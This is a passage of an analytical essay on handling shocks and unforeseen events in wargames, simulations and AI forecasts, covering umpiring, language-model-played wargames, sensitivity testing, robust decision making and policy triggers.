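The best-known case of organisers overruling a player comes from Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans couldn't intercept them, and struck first with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft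 carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They then ordered Van Riper's forces to leave some air defences where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade them to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stopped giving orders in protest. In its own report, the military later accepted that the ending had eventually become scripted because of the limits on the enemy.

There was a decent argument for the restart, since thousands of troops were available for about three weeks and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted the rest of that time. Some participants also thought the simulation had been unfair to the fleet's defences. But the restrictions that followed are much harder to defend, because they stopped the enemy from surprising anyone again, and officials still presented the exercise as support for the new methods of fighting it was meant to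 test. They could have recorded the sinking as the result of one game and then started another.

A shock created by a player is particularly valuable because the organisers didn't choose it. For example, a trailing company in an AI game might publish its most powerful model for anyone to download, ending a race that the facilitator had planned to run until evening. The facilitator should let the release succeed if possible. If they have to restore the race to keep the day going, they should tell the players so and record in the notes that the release had ended it.

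### When there is nothing but judgement

Rigid rules also depend on judgement. Someone had to decide that a project succeeds on a roll of 5 or 6, usually months earlier and without knowing what the players would try, whereas a facilitator knows the situation when making a ruling. There is no record of what happens after a company builds superhuman AI, so an expert's opinion, given at the time and with reasons, may be the best evidence available. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that some games will require human adjudicators and that designers should keep improving the tools that help them.

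This defence is convincing and compatible with Downes-Martin's argument. He objects to treating adjudicators as neutral, and a team can use experts without doing that. It can record what the adjudicators considered and why they ruled as they did, just as it does for players. It can also ask several of them to answer separately before they talk. Suppose three experts put the chance of a Chinese blockade at 10%, 30% and 60%. The facilitator can roll against the average, 33%, to keep the game moving, but should also report the spread to show how uncertain the estimate is.

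Subject matter experts (SMEs) do disagree. One contribution to a Naval War College forum, published in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), is titled "SME-on-SME Violence in War Games". A facilitator who settles such an argument privately and announces one outcome hides some of the game's most useful information.

### Signs that a shock has failed

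When organisers introduce events (injects) faster than players can act on them, players learn that their plans don't matter and spend their time waiting for the next inject. HAIWIRE's two-minute discussions are deliberately this fast, which is fine for practising incident response but poor for studying strategy. A facilitator can check for this problem by asking each team, between events, what it is trying to achieve over the next two turns. If the teams can't answer, the next turn should have no inject.

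A facilitator may also introduce a shock that keeps the game on its planned story. For example, two governments might agree to pause AI development before lunch, when the facilitator has prepared an afternoon about an arms race. The facilitator then announces a leak revealing that one of them has been cheating. Because leaks do happen, the facilitator can easily believe that this one is realistic, even if they wouldn't have introduced it had the talks been failing. To make this easier to check, the facilitator can write down what will happen and when before the game, and seal it in an envelope. If they later depart from that plan, they record the change and the reason in the notes.

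Sometimes nobody can explain why a shock came when it did, or the only reason is that the players looked bored. That is acceptable in a training game, but the timing is then not evidence of anything, so the report should not include any lesson that depends on it.

A shock may be badly timed because of a problem elsewhere in the game. CNA, an American research organisation, wrote *Wargame Pathologies* with the Naval War College in 2004. It divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, participants, analysis and audience, and collects the ways in which games fail. The timing problem can start with the objectives. If the sponsor wants a training day and the designer wants research, the facilitator will have to choose between making the session exciting and keeping it comparable with other sessions.

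### Games played by language models

Language models can now play all the parts in a game, including the facilitator's, which makes games easier to repeat. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which models play open-ended wargames in writing. It finished a round of HAIWIRE in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes 20 minutes or more.

They also tested a crisis between two invented countries that both claim the same province. A model played each leader as either a dove, told to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, told to put national goals first even if that meant war. In 20 runs of each combination, armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks.

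Hogan and Brennen take this as a sign that repeated games can reveal how personalities affect outcomes, but they caution against trusting the raw probabilities. The gap between two doves and two hawks is much too large to be luck, though luck could easily explain the gap between one conflict and four. However, the hawks' instructions described war as acceptable, so the result shows mainly that the models followed instructions. It offers little guidance on how much a real change of leader would alter the risk.

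Snow Globe also generates shocks. In a real crisis, riots or terrorist attacks can matter a great deal even though no leader ordered them. To get such events, Hogan and Brennen added the three words "Include unexpected consequences" to the facilitator's instructions. This worked surprisingly well, but it prompts the model to look for a surprise every turn, so the number of surprises can't show how often they happen in real crises. A designer could draw the timing from an estimated rate and use the model only to describe the event.

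*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a newer version that can create injects in response to players' decisions. That should make shocks more relevant and spare the facilitator from improvising, but two groups will then rarely face the same event, which makes their responses harder to compare. Saving a good inject and giving it to later groups would make that comparison possible.

Running many games solves the sampling problem. With 1,000 games that include a shock and 1,000 that don't, the uncertainty in the earlier example would shrink from about 28 percentage points either way to about 4. The designer could also change the size or date of the investment and rerun all the games overnight.

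The extra precision concerns the model's behaviour, though. If a model tends to make leaders too aggressive, it will do so in all 2,000 games, and running more won't correct this. Using models from different companies helps a little, but they learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the small one Hogan and Brennen recommended, which could run on a gaming laptop and sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that players hadn't made. The newer models should produce more sensible stories, but they still have no record of a trillion-dollar investment in one lab to learn from.

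Giving people and models the same shocks is one way to look for such errors. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each acted as a committee of senior American officials after a destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked its rescue. Both received the same background and injects, while people played China. Different injects therefore can't explain any difference in their decisions, but with only one game each, chance or the makeup of the human team could. Repeating the GPT-4 side many times would show whether the human decisions fell within its usual range.

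AI models can also play the opponent. NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) evaluates an AI adversary in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. The adversary's design represents a state's goals, its institutions and the thresholds at which it would escalate. If the designer sets a low threshold, a small shock will start a war and the game will seem to show that the region is fragile, so the designer needs to justify the threshold as well as the shock.

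A wargame without dice can still involve luck. Contrary Research offers a game inspired by AI 2027 in which five teams submit decisions and an AI game master narrates the results and creates new crises. Contrary Research says the game has no dice and no luck, and that only the quality of the teams' strategies matters. But language models usually produce different text when asked the same question again, and Hogan and Brennen deliberately kept that randomness so that repeated games would show a range of outcomes. A team could lose to a crisis that the game master would not have created on a second attempt. Submitting the same decisions 20 times and counting how often the crisis appears would show how much luck was involved.

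## Testing whether the results are arbitrary

Running a simulation or a game thousands of times averages out luck, but every run still contains the shocks that the designer chose. The designer's freedom to choose them is the best reason for leaving shocks out altogether. If a designer can choose among ten causes, six dates and five sizes, there are 300 possible versions of one shock. Even if only 2% of them support the conclusion the designer favours, the designer has six to pick from. Readers see only the chosen version, with a plausible story attached, and don't learn about the other 299.

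Even an honest designer who expects a trailing lab to catch up will probably look harder for mistakes in the runs where it doesn't.

A single unexplained number can decide a result even in a model without shocks. One of the two models behind AI 2027's forecast extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In one version, the first doubling of task length took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the forecasters had neither explained the 10% nor allowed for any uncertainty in it. Yet with that figure the doubling times add up to

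4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so AI reaches tasks of unlimited length in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15-minute tasks to 15-nanosecond tasks. The median date for superhuman programmers moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the 10% reduction. It uses Eli Lifland's task length for a superhuman programmer, ten working years, and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year. It ignores the rest of the model. Starting from 15-minute tasks, AI reaches that length in 37 months with the 10% reduction, 51 months with a 5% reduction and 73 months with none.

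### What leaving a shock out assumes

Leaving a shock out of a simulation is also a choice, because it sets the shock's probability to zero. In the earlier example of a race between two labs, the trailing lab had a 26% chance of overtaking the leader within four years at 0.25 funding shocks a year, and a 9% chance at half that rate. Without shocks its chance was zero, a figure few designers would defend.

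Designers can also influence the result by choosing which shocks to leave out. They can make advanced AI arrive earlier in the model by omitting a war over Taiwan and keeping the giant investment, or later by doing the reverse, and they can describe either omission as caution.

But the argument about zero has limits. A written scenario can omit an event without implying anything about its probability. If a trend already includes past shocks, leaving out further ones assumes only that shocks won't become more frequent or larger. And even if zero is a poor estimate, 0.25 isn't necessarily a good one.

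A designer can pick a shock to suit a conclusion, so one run with one hand-picked shock is almost worthless as evidence of what is likely. A strict rule of omitting every shock has an advantage here, because the designer can't adjust it. But this objection is much weaker if the designer commits to the shocks before seeing any results and then publishes how the results change when the shocks are varied. It therefore makes sense to include shocks in a simulation if the designer is willing to test them.

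### Before running the model

The designer should write down the shocks, their rates and sizes, and the conclusion they are meant to test, such as "the agency should train inspectors for a third lab". The designer should then give a dated copy to somebody else. Mistakes can still be corrected afterwards, but the designer should publish the results from both versions.

Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, give a reason for this precaution. They cite research that found three risk factors in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the people involved thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. The group says all three are present in wargaming, but that this doesn't prove anyone has cheated. People who write AI scenarios usually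 have strong opinions about the future of AI, and hardly anyone tries to reproduce their work.

Committing in advance is less useful when the model is simple, because an experienced designer can guess what each rate will produce. Some people should therefore write the events and others estimate their rates, as Carpenter and colleagues also recommend. The estimators shouldn't know which conclusion each event supports. The designer can also mix in a few events with known rates, such as a large company changing its chief executive (about 11% a year), to check the estimators' accuracy. If one estimator thinks a funding shock happens 0.125 times a year and another says 0.25, the designer should run both rates, since an average would hide the disagreement.

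### Changing the shock

The next tests remove the shock, change its date and size, and replace its cause. The table shows these tests applied to the race, in which the trailing lab starts with a fifth of the leader's computing power and each shock triples what the trailing lab has.

| Change to the race | Chance of overtaking, 0.25 shocks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| No shocks | 0% |
| New chips take two years to arrive | 9% |
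| Each shock doubles the lab's computing power | 8% |
| Each shock multiplies it by six | 63% |
| The shock is a merger with the only other lab | 0% |

Running the model without the shock shows how much of the result the shock accounts for, which in this case is all of it. Larger models often determine other events at random, such as election results. The versions with and without the shock should use the same random numbers for those events, or the designer may mistake the effect of a different election result for an effect of the investment.

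A shock can also come too late to matter. If new chips take two years to arrive, only shocks in the first two of the four years can affect the outcome, which lowers the chance of an effect as much as halving the rate of shocks would. In a written scenario, the designer can move the shock a year earlier and a year later and see whether the ending still makes sense.

The size of each shock affects the result only when it changes how many shocks the trailing lab needs. Any multiplier from about 2.3 to just under 5 gives the same 26%, because the lab needs two shocks throughout that range. It needs three if each shock only doubles its computing power, and one if the multiplier is above 5. A designer who has chosen a multiplier of 4.9 should also report the result at 5.1.

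Replacing the cause is worthwhile even when the effect seems identical. A subsidy that tripled the trailing lab's computing power at the same rate would leave the 26% unchanged. A merger with a third lab twice its size would also triple its computing power, but could happen only once, so the trailing lab could not get beyond three-fifths of the leader's total. The 26% therefore holds only for causes that can recur.

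### Asking a second team

The hardest test to arrange is having a second team repeat the exercise with the same question and background data, but without seeing the first team's shocks or results. Sarma and colleagues write that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce influential AI forecasting models, find coding errors in them or test other assumptions. Besides replication, they want competing models with different structures, and "red teams" to construct scenarios in which a leading forecast fails. They also suggest a shared record of each model's assumptions, so readers can see which assumptions make two forecasts differ.

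The AI 2027 dispute suggests how much each kind of check can change a forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters denied that the model was bad but said they had paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The main correction would have made the median date about nine months later. The forecasters then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Rebuilding the model moved the date several times as far as the main correction would have, so a second team should probably build its own model before checking the first team's code.

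Agreement between the teams means little if both relied on the same sources.

### Whether the decision changes

Few numbers will survive all this unchanged, and they don't have to. A result is useful if the recommended action stays the same. Suppose that a government would lose $10 billion if the trailing lab overtook the leader while officials were unprepared, and that a precaution would prevent the whole loss. The precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

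chance of overtaking × loss prevented > cost

At a 9% chance, the expected saving is $900 million, and at 26% it is $2.6 billion. A precaution that costs $500 million, or 5% of the loss, is worth taking at both rates. One that costs $1.5 billion, or 15%, is worth taking only at the higher rate, so whether to recommend it depends on which rate the designer chose.

The designer can work backward to find the shock rate at which each precaution breaks even. The cheaper one breaks even if the trailing lab has about one shock every 11 years, and the more expensive one if it has about one every six. It is easier to argue about whether shocks come more often than once every six years than to agree on an exact rate. But the funding record is too short to settle that argument, because it fits rates both above and below once every six years.

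"Stable" also means stable only under the assumptions that the designer has tried. If the precaution works only half the time, the expected saving at the lower rate falls to $450 million, and even the $500 million version is no longer worth it. If the leader doubles its own computing power after every shock, the chance of overtaking was only 2% at the higher rate, and neither precaution pays. (A cautious government might still buy one, as people buy insurance that costs more than their average loss.)

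### Searching for failures

Changing one assumption at a time can miss dangers that come from combinations. The 2026 paper *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* makes this criticism of small scenario sets, and the race between two labs illustrates it. The chance of overtaking stays at 26% if each shock quadruples the trailing lab's computing power instead of tripling it, or if the leader starts 3.5 times ahead instead of five. With both changes, one shock is enough and the chance rises to 63%.

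Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is a way to search for such combinations. Analysts start with a plan and a list of things they don't know. They run the plan through thousands of combinations, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan and run it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. According to *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), the method doesn't need probabilities for the inputs, but running so many futures takes a lot of computing.

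The search for failures is called scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines it as identifying the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described a widely used version in which an algorithm looks for simple ranges of a few inputs that contain many failures and few successes. Its performance is measured by coverage, the percentage of all failures that are inside the ranges, and density, the percentage of runs inside the ranges that are failures.

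For example, a plan to inspect only today's two largest labs might fail in 1,000 runs out of 10,000. The algorithm finds 900 runs that combine more than 0.2 funding shocks a year with chips that arrive within six months, and the plan fails in 720 of them. Those 720 are 72% of all the failures (coverage) and 80% of the 900 runs (density). The agency learns which two conditions to watch, but it can't conclude that its plan has a 10% chance of failing, because the designer decided how many runs of each kind to include.

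One of the largest published applications is a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states carried out the study with help from RAND. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures, then simulated each one month by month to 2060. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

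Under existing management, the lake was at risk when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average flow during an eight-year drought was below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) These conditions had occurred in the historical record, so planners could hardly dismiss them as a modeller's invention.

The analysts then tested plans that added measures such as desalination and conservation whenever lake levels or recent flows dropped below set points. In futures with declining supplies, the two plans that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A plan that put more emphasis on the environment protected the lake less well but cost about $5 billion. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is around 30%, all the measures considered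 would probably not be enough. As with the two precautions above, probability enters at the end of the analysis, as a threshold that people can debate.

The main objection to robust decision making is that somebody still chooses the ranges to search. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested how much this choice matters for hundreds of holders of water rights in the upper part of the same river basin. They ran the analysis with four sets of futures: one centred on recent history, one based on climate projections, one based on reconstructions of the distant past, and one wide enough to span the other three. The choice of set changed which uncertainties appeared to matter most and which users appeared best able to withstand a shortage. Such searches also usually assume that the uncertain factors are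 independent, which they may not be.

The same thing would happen in the race. A designer who tried multipliers from 2.5 to 4.5 would conclude that a shock's size makes no difference, while one who tried 2 to 6 would find that it matters enormously. Quinn and colleagues recommend using several competing hypotheses about the future, according to Eos, a science magazine. For AI, one set of ranges could come from the funding record, another from people who expect a crash in investment, and a third from people who expect governments to take over.

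Designers can also choose what "robust" means, and *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) compares several approaches. Suppose plan A loses $2 billion in nine of ten futures and $20 billion in the tenth, while plan B loses $6 billion in all ten. If robustness means keeping losses to $5 billion or less in as many futures as possible, A is more robust, because it succeeds in nine and B in none. But B is more robust when plans are judged by how much worse they can turn out than the alternative, which is at most $4 billion for B and $14 billion for A. Designers should choose the definition before seeing which plan it favours.

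With robust decision making, the designer therefore still has discretion, but over ranges and definitions instead of single numbers. This is a considerable improvement because a critic can widen a range and run the search again.

### What a game can show

Wargames can rarely supply the rates that these calculations need. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". At best, it points to possibilities and potential causal links, and people need judgement to apply it. If players respond to a trillion-dollar investment by nationalising the lab, the game shows that people in those roles might do so, but not how likely a real government is to do the same.

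Some knowledge from games is more reliable because people can check it outside the game. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally. An AI exercise might reveal that none of the officials present knows who has the legal power to shut down a lab, and a lawyer could then check who does.

Counting how often something happens across different games is much riskier. Rubel criticises a military organisation for giving findings more weight the more often they came up. The same senior experts tended to attend successive games and make similar comments, so their opinions counted several times. He also gives an invented example in which one type of ship looks vulnerable because several sink in each of two games, although in one game the umpires sank them on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports.

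The same caution applies to Intelligence Rising, where scarce chips drove China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of recent games. That is good evidence that chips could be a motive, but it doesn't mean the real chance is one in three. Players also tend to be more aggressive than real leaders, partly because no lives are at stake and they face no consequences after the last turn.

Counting outcomes makes sense when designers run the same simple game many times to study something players really do, such as passing on orders. Rubel accepts the results of such experiments as valid statistics. Comparing groups with and without a shock can likewise show how the shock changes players' choices, but not how it would change a government's.

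Rubel gives more weight to the outcome of a game with fixed rules than to an outcome that umpires decide, as long as the rules represent reality well. Nobody can yet check whether they do for a race to superhuman AI. Umpires may start from the situation the sponsor needs by a certain time and work backwards to events that could have produced it. An umpired game can expose a flaw in a plan but can't show who would win.

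Even a well-run game may not show how likely its events are. Downes-Martin and colleagues list conditions for a valid game, which they call necessary but insufficient: the sponsor's aims suit a game and shape its design, people play it as designed, the report is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. None of these conditions concerns probability, and the last is doubtful, since a sponsor may accept a game because it likes the result. The group also recommends an independent review board, and would let sponsors play the opposing side but not play their own side or adjudicate. The rule against adjudicating is sensible if, as Downes-Martin argues, adjudicators are dominant players.

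Rubel rejects treating a freak dice roll as a stand-in for all the shocks that a game's designers left out. In a class at the Naval War College, a small fleet beat a much larger one after a ten-sided die came up 1 or 2 five times in a row. The chance of that is about three in ten thousand, but nothing connected this figure to the chance that real events would favour the smaller fleet so heavily.

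When the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in 1942, an improbable dice roll had American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, and the umpires put the carrier back. Rubel thinks they were right, because bombers of that kind had rarely hit ships, though historians have cited the decision as a sign of overconfidence. Somebody also asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, since their plan relied on surprise. Sending more search aircraft to the northeast would have been an easy precaution, and they didn't need to know the probability of an ambush to take it, but they never added it to the plan. Japan lost four carriers in the battle to American carriers waiting in that area.

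## Preparing for shocks that nobody has named

Extra search aircraft at Midway could have spotted any fleet approaching from the northeast, whatever had brought it there. Precautions like this are the main defence against black swans, which a designer can't put into a model.

A deck of event cards can produce only the shocks that somebody wrote down. A jump process can produce a larger shock than anyone expected, but only in variables the designer chose. For example, a model with random jumps in computing power might give one lab a thousand times more chips, but it would never produce a discovery that made chips unimportant. Players in a game sometimes come up with events the designer hadn't thought of, but the game still leaves out anything nobody at the table has imagined.

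A designer can still leave room for events the model omits, decide how to revise the model when one occurs, and work out how large a disturbance a plan can withstand.

### Room for "something else"

The simplest way to allow for unnamed shocks is a residual category, a share of the probability that the designer reserves for outcomes not on the list. Suppose a team has four scenarios and, assuming that the list is complete, gives a total probability of 80% to those in which its plan works. If the team then reserves 15% for "something else", the four scenarios share the other 85%, and the plan works in 80% of that, or 68%. Nobody knows whether the plan would work in the reserved 15%, so its chance of success is between 68% and 83%.

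People tend to make the residual category too small. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 study), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and the mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. A second group saw the diagram without three of the branches. They should have assigned all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but barely noticed what was missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow found that a main reason was availability, the tendency to underrate causes that don't come easily to mind. A team that has spent months on its own list of AI shocks probably has the same problem.

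The designer can roughly check the size against past shocks, using a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The designer sorts past shocks into kinds, counts the kinds that have appeared only once, and divides by the total number of shocks. If there have been 20 shocks and four were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next shock will be of a new kind is about 20%. This estimate depends on how the designer sorts the shocks, because treating subsidies and private funding rounds as separate kinds will produce more kinds that appear only once. The 20% is a share of shocks, so the designer still has to multiply it by how often shocks happen to estimate how often new kinds will appear.

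The main weakness of a residual category such as "something else" is that it gives a government no guidance on what to do, including how to train its staff. A footnote in the 2017 paper *Quantum probability updating from zero prior* notes that reserving some belief for improbable possibilities doesn't create the missing option.

Some philosophers also doubt that the category makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that defining "everything else" seems to require a grasp of everything, including things the person can't describe. They accept that people can hold beliefs about vaguely defined possibilities, but don't think that rationality requires a residual category. A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by tying the category to a result that people can check. For example, "something not on our list puts a different lab in front by 2030"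 could turn out to be false, unlike "something else happens".

It also helps to record whether the unknown events are likely to be good or bad. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, propose a theory in which people have a probability of discovering unknown consequences and also attach a value to them. Two officials might both reserve 15% for the unknown, but the one who expects mostly harmful surprises will pay more for precautions. (Carpenter and colleagues leave their class of unimagined events out of their risk total, so a reader has to supply both figures.)

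### When a new possibility turns up

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and raises the probabilities of the rest by the same proportion. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the reverse process. When people discover a new possibility, they lower the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion to give it some probability, so the old ones keep the same ratios to each other.

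Suppose a designer gives Lab A a 50% chance of leading in 2030, Lab B 30% and Lab C 20%. Then several governments announce a joint lab that nobody had considered, and the designer gives it 20%. The other three now share 80%, so A falls to 40%, B to 24% and C to 16%. A is still two and a half times as likely to lead as C.

Karni and Vierø apply the rule to outcomes that people had never imagined and to ones they had wrongly thought impossible. Columbus could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he didn't know about. French doctors in Panama knew about standing water and yellow fever, but not that standing water helped to spread the disease. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls.

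The theory doesn't supply the 20% for the new lab. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply people's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the designer still has to estimate the number.

A more serious problem is that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. It is now reasonable to think an affair less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, than you did before.

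The same could happen with the labs. If the governments plan to create their joint lab by taking over most of Lab B, the joint lab's 20% should come mainly from B. The new figures might be 50% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 20% for the joint lab.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples with a two-step account in which people first revise their list of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to the new list. A designer can sensibly follow the same steps, starting by asking whether the new entry replaces, splits or overlaps with an old one. The proportional rule is then a reasonable default, as long as the designer records the reason for any exception.

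If the model has a residual category, the designer can take the new entry's probability from there, but should then top the category up from the named outcomes. Otherwise, a category that starts at 15% and loses 5% to each discovery will be empty after three discoveries. The model would then assign no probability to unlisted events, even though three such events had just shown that its list was incomplete.

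### Ranking outcomes by surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to avoid this reshuffling. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains his alternative, in which a person rates how surprised they would be by each outcome, given how they see the world now. A score of zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the highest score means complete astonishment. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, and adding another doesn't change the existing scores.

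Shackle was thinking of "crucial decisions", which change the circumstances in which they are made, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. One example is Shell's decision to cut capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. Shackle later wrote to Shell's chief economist about the "essential unity" between his theory and the company's scenarios. Shell kept probabilities out of its scenarios because people lost interest in futures labelled unlikely, even very damaging ones.

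A person choosing between plans picks out the gain and the loss from each that draw the most attention, based on their size and how surprising they would be. For example, a hypothetical government is deciding whether to buy all its AI services from the leading lab or split the work between two.

| Outcome | Surprise, from 0 to 10 | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lab stays ahead | 0 | Gains $2 billion | Gains $1 billion |
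| A rival overtakes it | 2 | Loses $3 billion | Loses $0.5 billion |
| The leading lab goes bankrupt | 8 | Loses $4 billion | Loses $1 billion |

With one supplier, the $3 billion loss gets more attention than the $4 billion loss, because the bankruptcy that would cause the larger loss would be so surprising. One supplier therefore offers a possible gain of $2 billion and a possible loss of $3 billion, while two suppliers offer a possible gain of $1 billion and a possible loss of $0.5 billion. A cautious official would choose two suppliers. If somebody later suggests that a court might break up the leading lab, the official can give that a score of 5 without changing the other scores.

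The method suits written scenarios and games, where a designer may have no basis for probabilities. It is much less useful in a simulation, which requires estimates of how often events happen. It also discards a lot of information. Bankruptcy played no part in the final choice, and a plan with ten plausible ways to lose $3 billion would look no worse than a plan with one. Adding a new event to the list is easy, but somebody still has to think of it first.

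### Starting from the plan's failure

Bank regulators use a method called reverse stress testing, which depends less on imagining causes. It starts with a bank's failure and works back to what could bring it about. An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and works out what would happen to the bank.

A designer can do the same for an AI policy that assumes rivals lag by a year. Suppose a government requires the leading lab to test each new model for six months before using it to build the next one. Officials think this is safe because the nearest rival would need 12 months to match the new model. The policy fails if the rival matches it before the tests end, which happens when

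j + s × T ≥ L

Here L is the rival's lag in months at its usual pace, and T is the length of the tests. The rival's speed, s, is 1 at its usual pace and 2 at twice that pace. Any one-off jump by the rival is j, measured in months of progress. If everything goes to plan, the left side is 6 and the right side is 12. The table shows what would use up the difference.

| Disturbance | Size at which the policy fails |
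|---|---|
| The rival makes a one-off jump | Six months of progress |
| The rival speeds up when the tests begin | Twice its usual pace |
| The tests overrun | Six extra months |
| Officials misjudged the lag | A true lag of six months or less |
| The rival jumps and also speeds up | Three months of progress and 1.5 times its usual pace |

The last row shows two disturbances that would be harmless separately. Analysts also use robust decision making to find such combinations, but for a simple policy, one line of arithmetic may be enough.

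None of these figures depends on the cause. The rival could gain six months from a merger, a published algorithm or something nobody has imagined. If the earlier estimates for Anthropic apply to the rival, doubling its computing power would gain it between five weeks and six months, so it would need between twice and about 30 times its planned computing power to gain six months. Money alone might therefore not be enough. Stealing the leader's model would remove the whole lag at once.

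Shortening the tests from six months to four would make the policy safer against all these causes. It could then withstand a jump of nearly eight months, or a rival moving at almost three times its usual pace. But shorter tests might miss a dangerous flaw, so it may be better to keep them at six months and measure the rival's lag more often.

The formula covers only one kind of failure. The tests could also pass a dangerous model, or the lab could ignore the results. The exercise should therefore start with a list of ways the policy could fail, and somebody outside the team should add to it. That list will be incomplete too, but it is usually easier to list what a plan depends on than everything that could happen.

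### Deciding when to think again

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 RAND review of AI forecasting, recommend that AI strategies be flexible enough to pursue different objectives as circumstances change, adaptive enough to respond to unanticipated developments, and robust to shocks. In the testing policy, a law that lets officials change the length of the tests provides flexibility, a team that can quickly work out what a strange event means provides adaptiveness, and a wide margin over the rival provides robustness. The reviewers particularly emphasize flexibility and adaptiveness because AI may advance faster than fixed investments allow for. These recommendations are their judgement, and they report no trial of them.

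They also recommend explicit, observable triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, anyone planning for slow progress should revise their assumptions. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance and disagree about what it means when AI crosses one.

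A trigger should therefore start a review with a deadline, and any cheap steps that officials can easily reverse. The two triggers below are for an agency that inspects the two largest AI labs.

| | Funding | Change of leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Within 12 months, a smaller lab signs contracts that would give it three times the computing power the agency had forecast | A lab's chief executive leaves, or half its board changes within 30 days |
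| Action | Re-estimate the lab's lag within 30 days and start training inspectors for a third lab | Within two days, ask who can now stop a release and whether earlier safety commitments still stand |

The funding trigger uses signed contracts because announced sums can be far too high. It counts computing power instead of dollars, so a subsidy or a merger would also set it off. It adds up contracts over 12 months, which makes it harder for a lab to avoid inspection by splitting a large deal. A simpler rule, such as "any record funding round", would have gone off twice in 2026.

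The leadership trigger needs a short deadline, because a monthly review could have missed Altman's entire absence from OpenAI. If five labs changed chief executives at the usual rate, together they would set off this trigger roughly once every two years, or somewhat more often with the rule about boards. That frequency is acceptable when the first step is only a phone call.

Neither trigger would catch a completely new kind of event. To catch one, the agency could track ten figures, such as chip prices and the number of researchers changing labs, and hold a review whenever one falls outside its model's 99% prediction range. With monthly checks, an accurate model would produce about one false alarm a year. A 95% range would produce about six, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

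A trigger also needs a response prepared in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments wait for observable effects on jobs before adjusting labour policy, but point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up. A government that starts this work only when the trigger is met will be too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

### The cost of general preparedness

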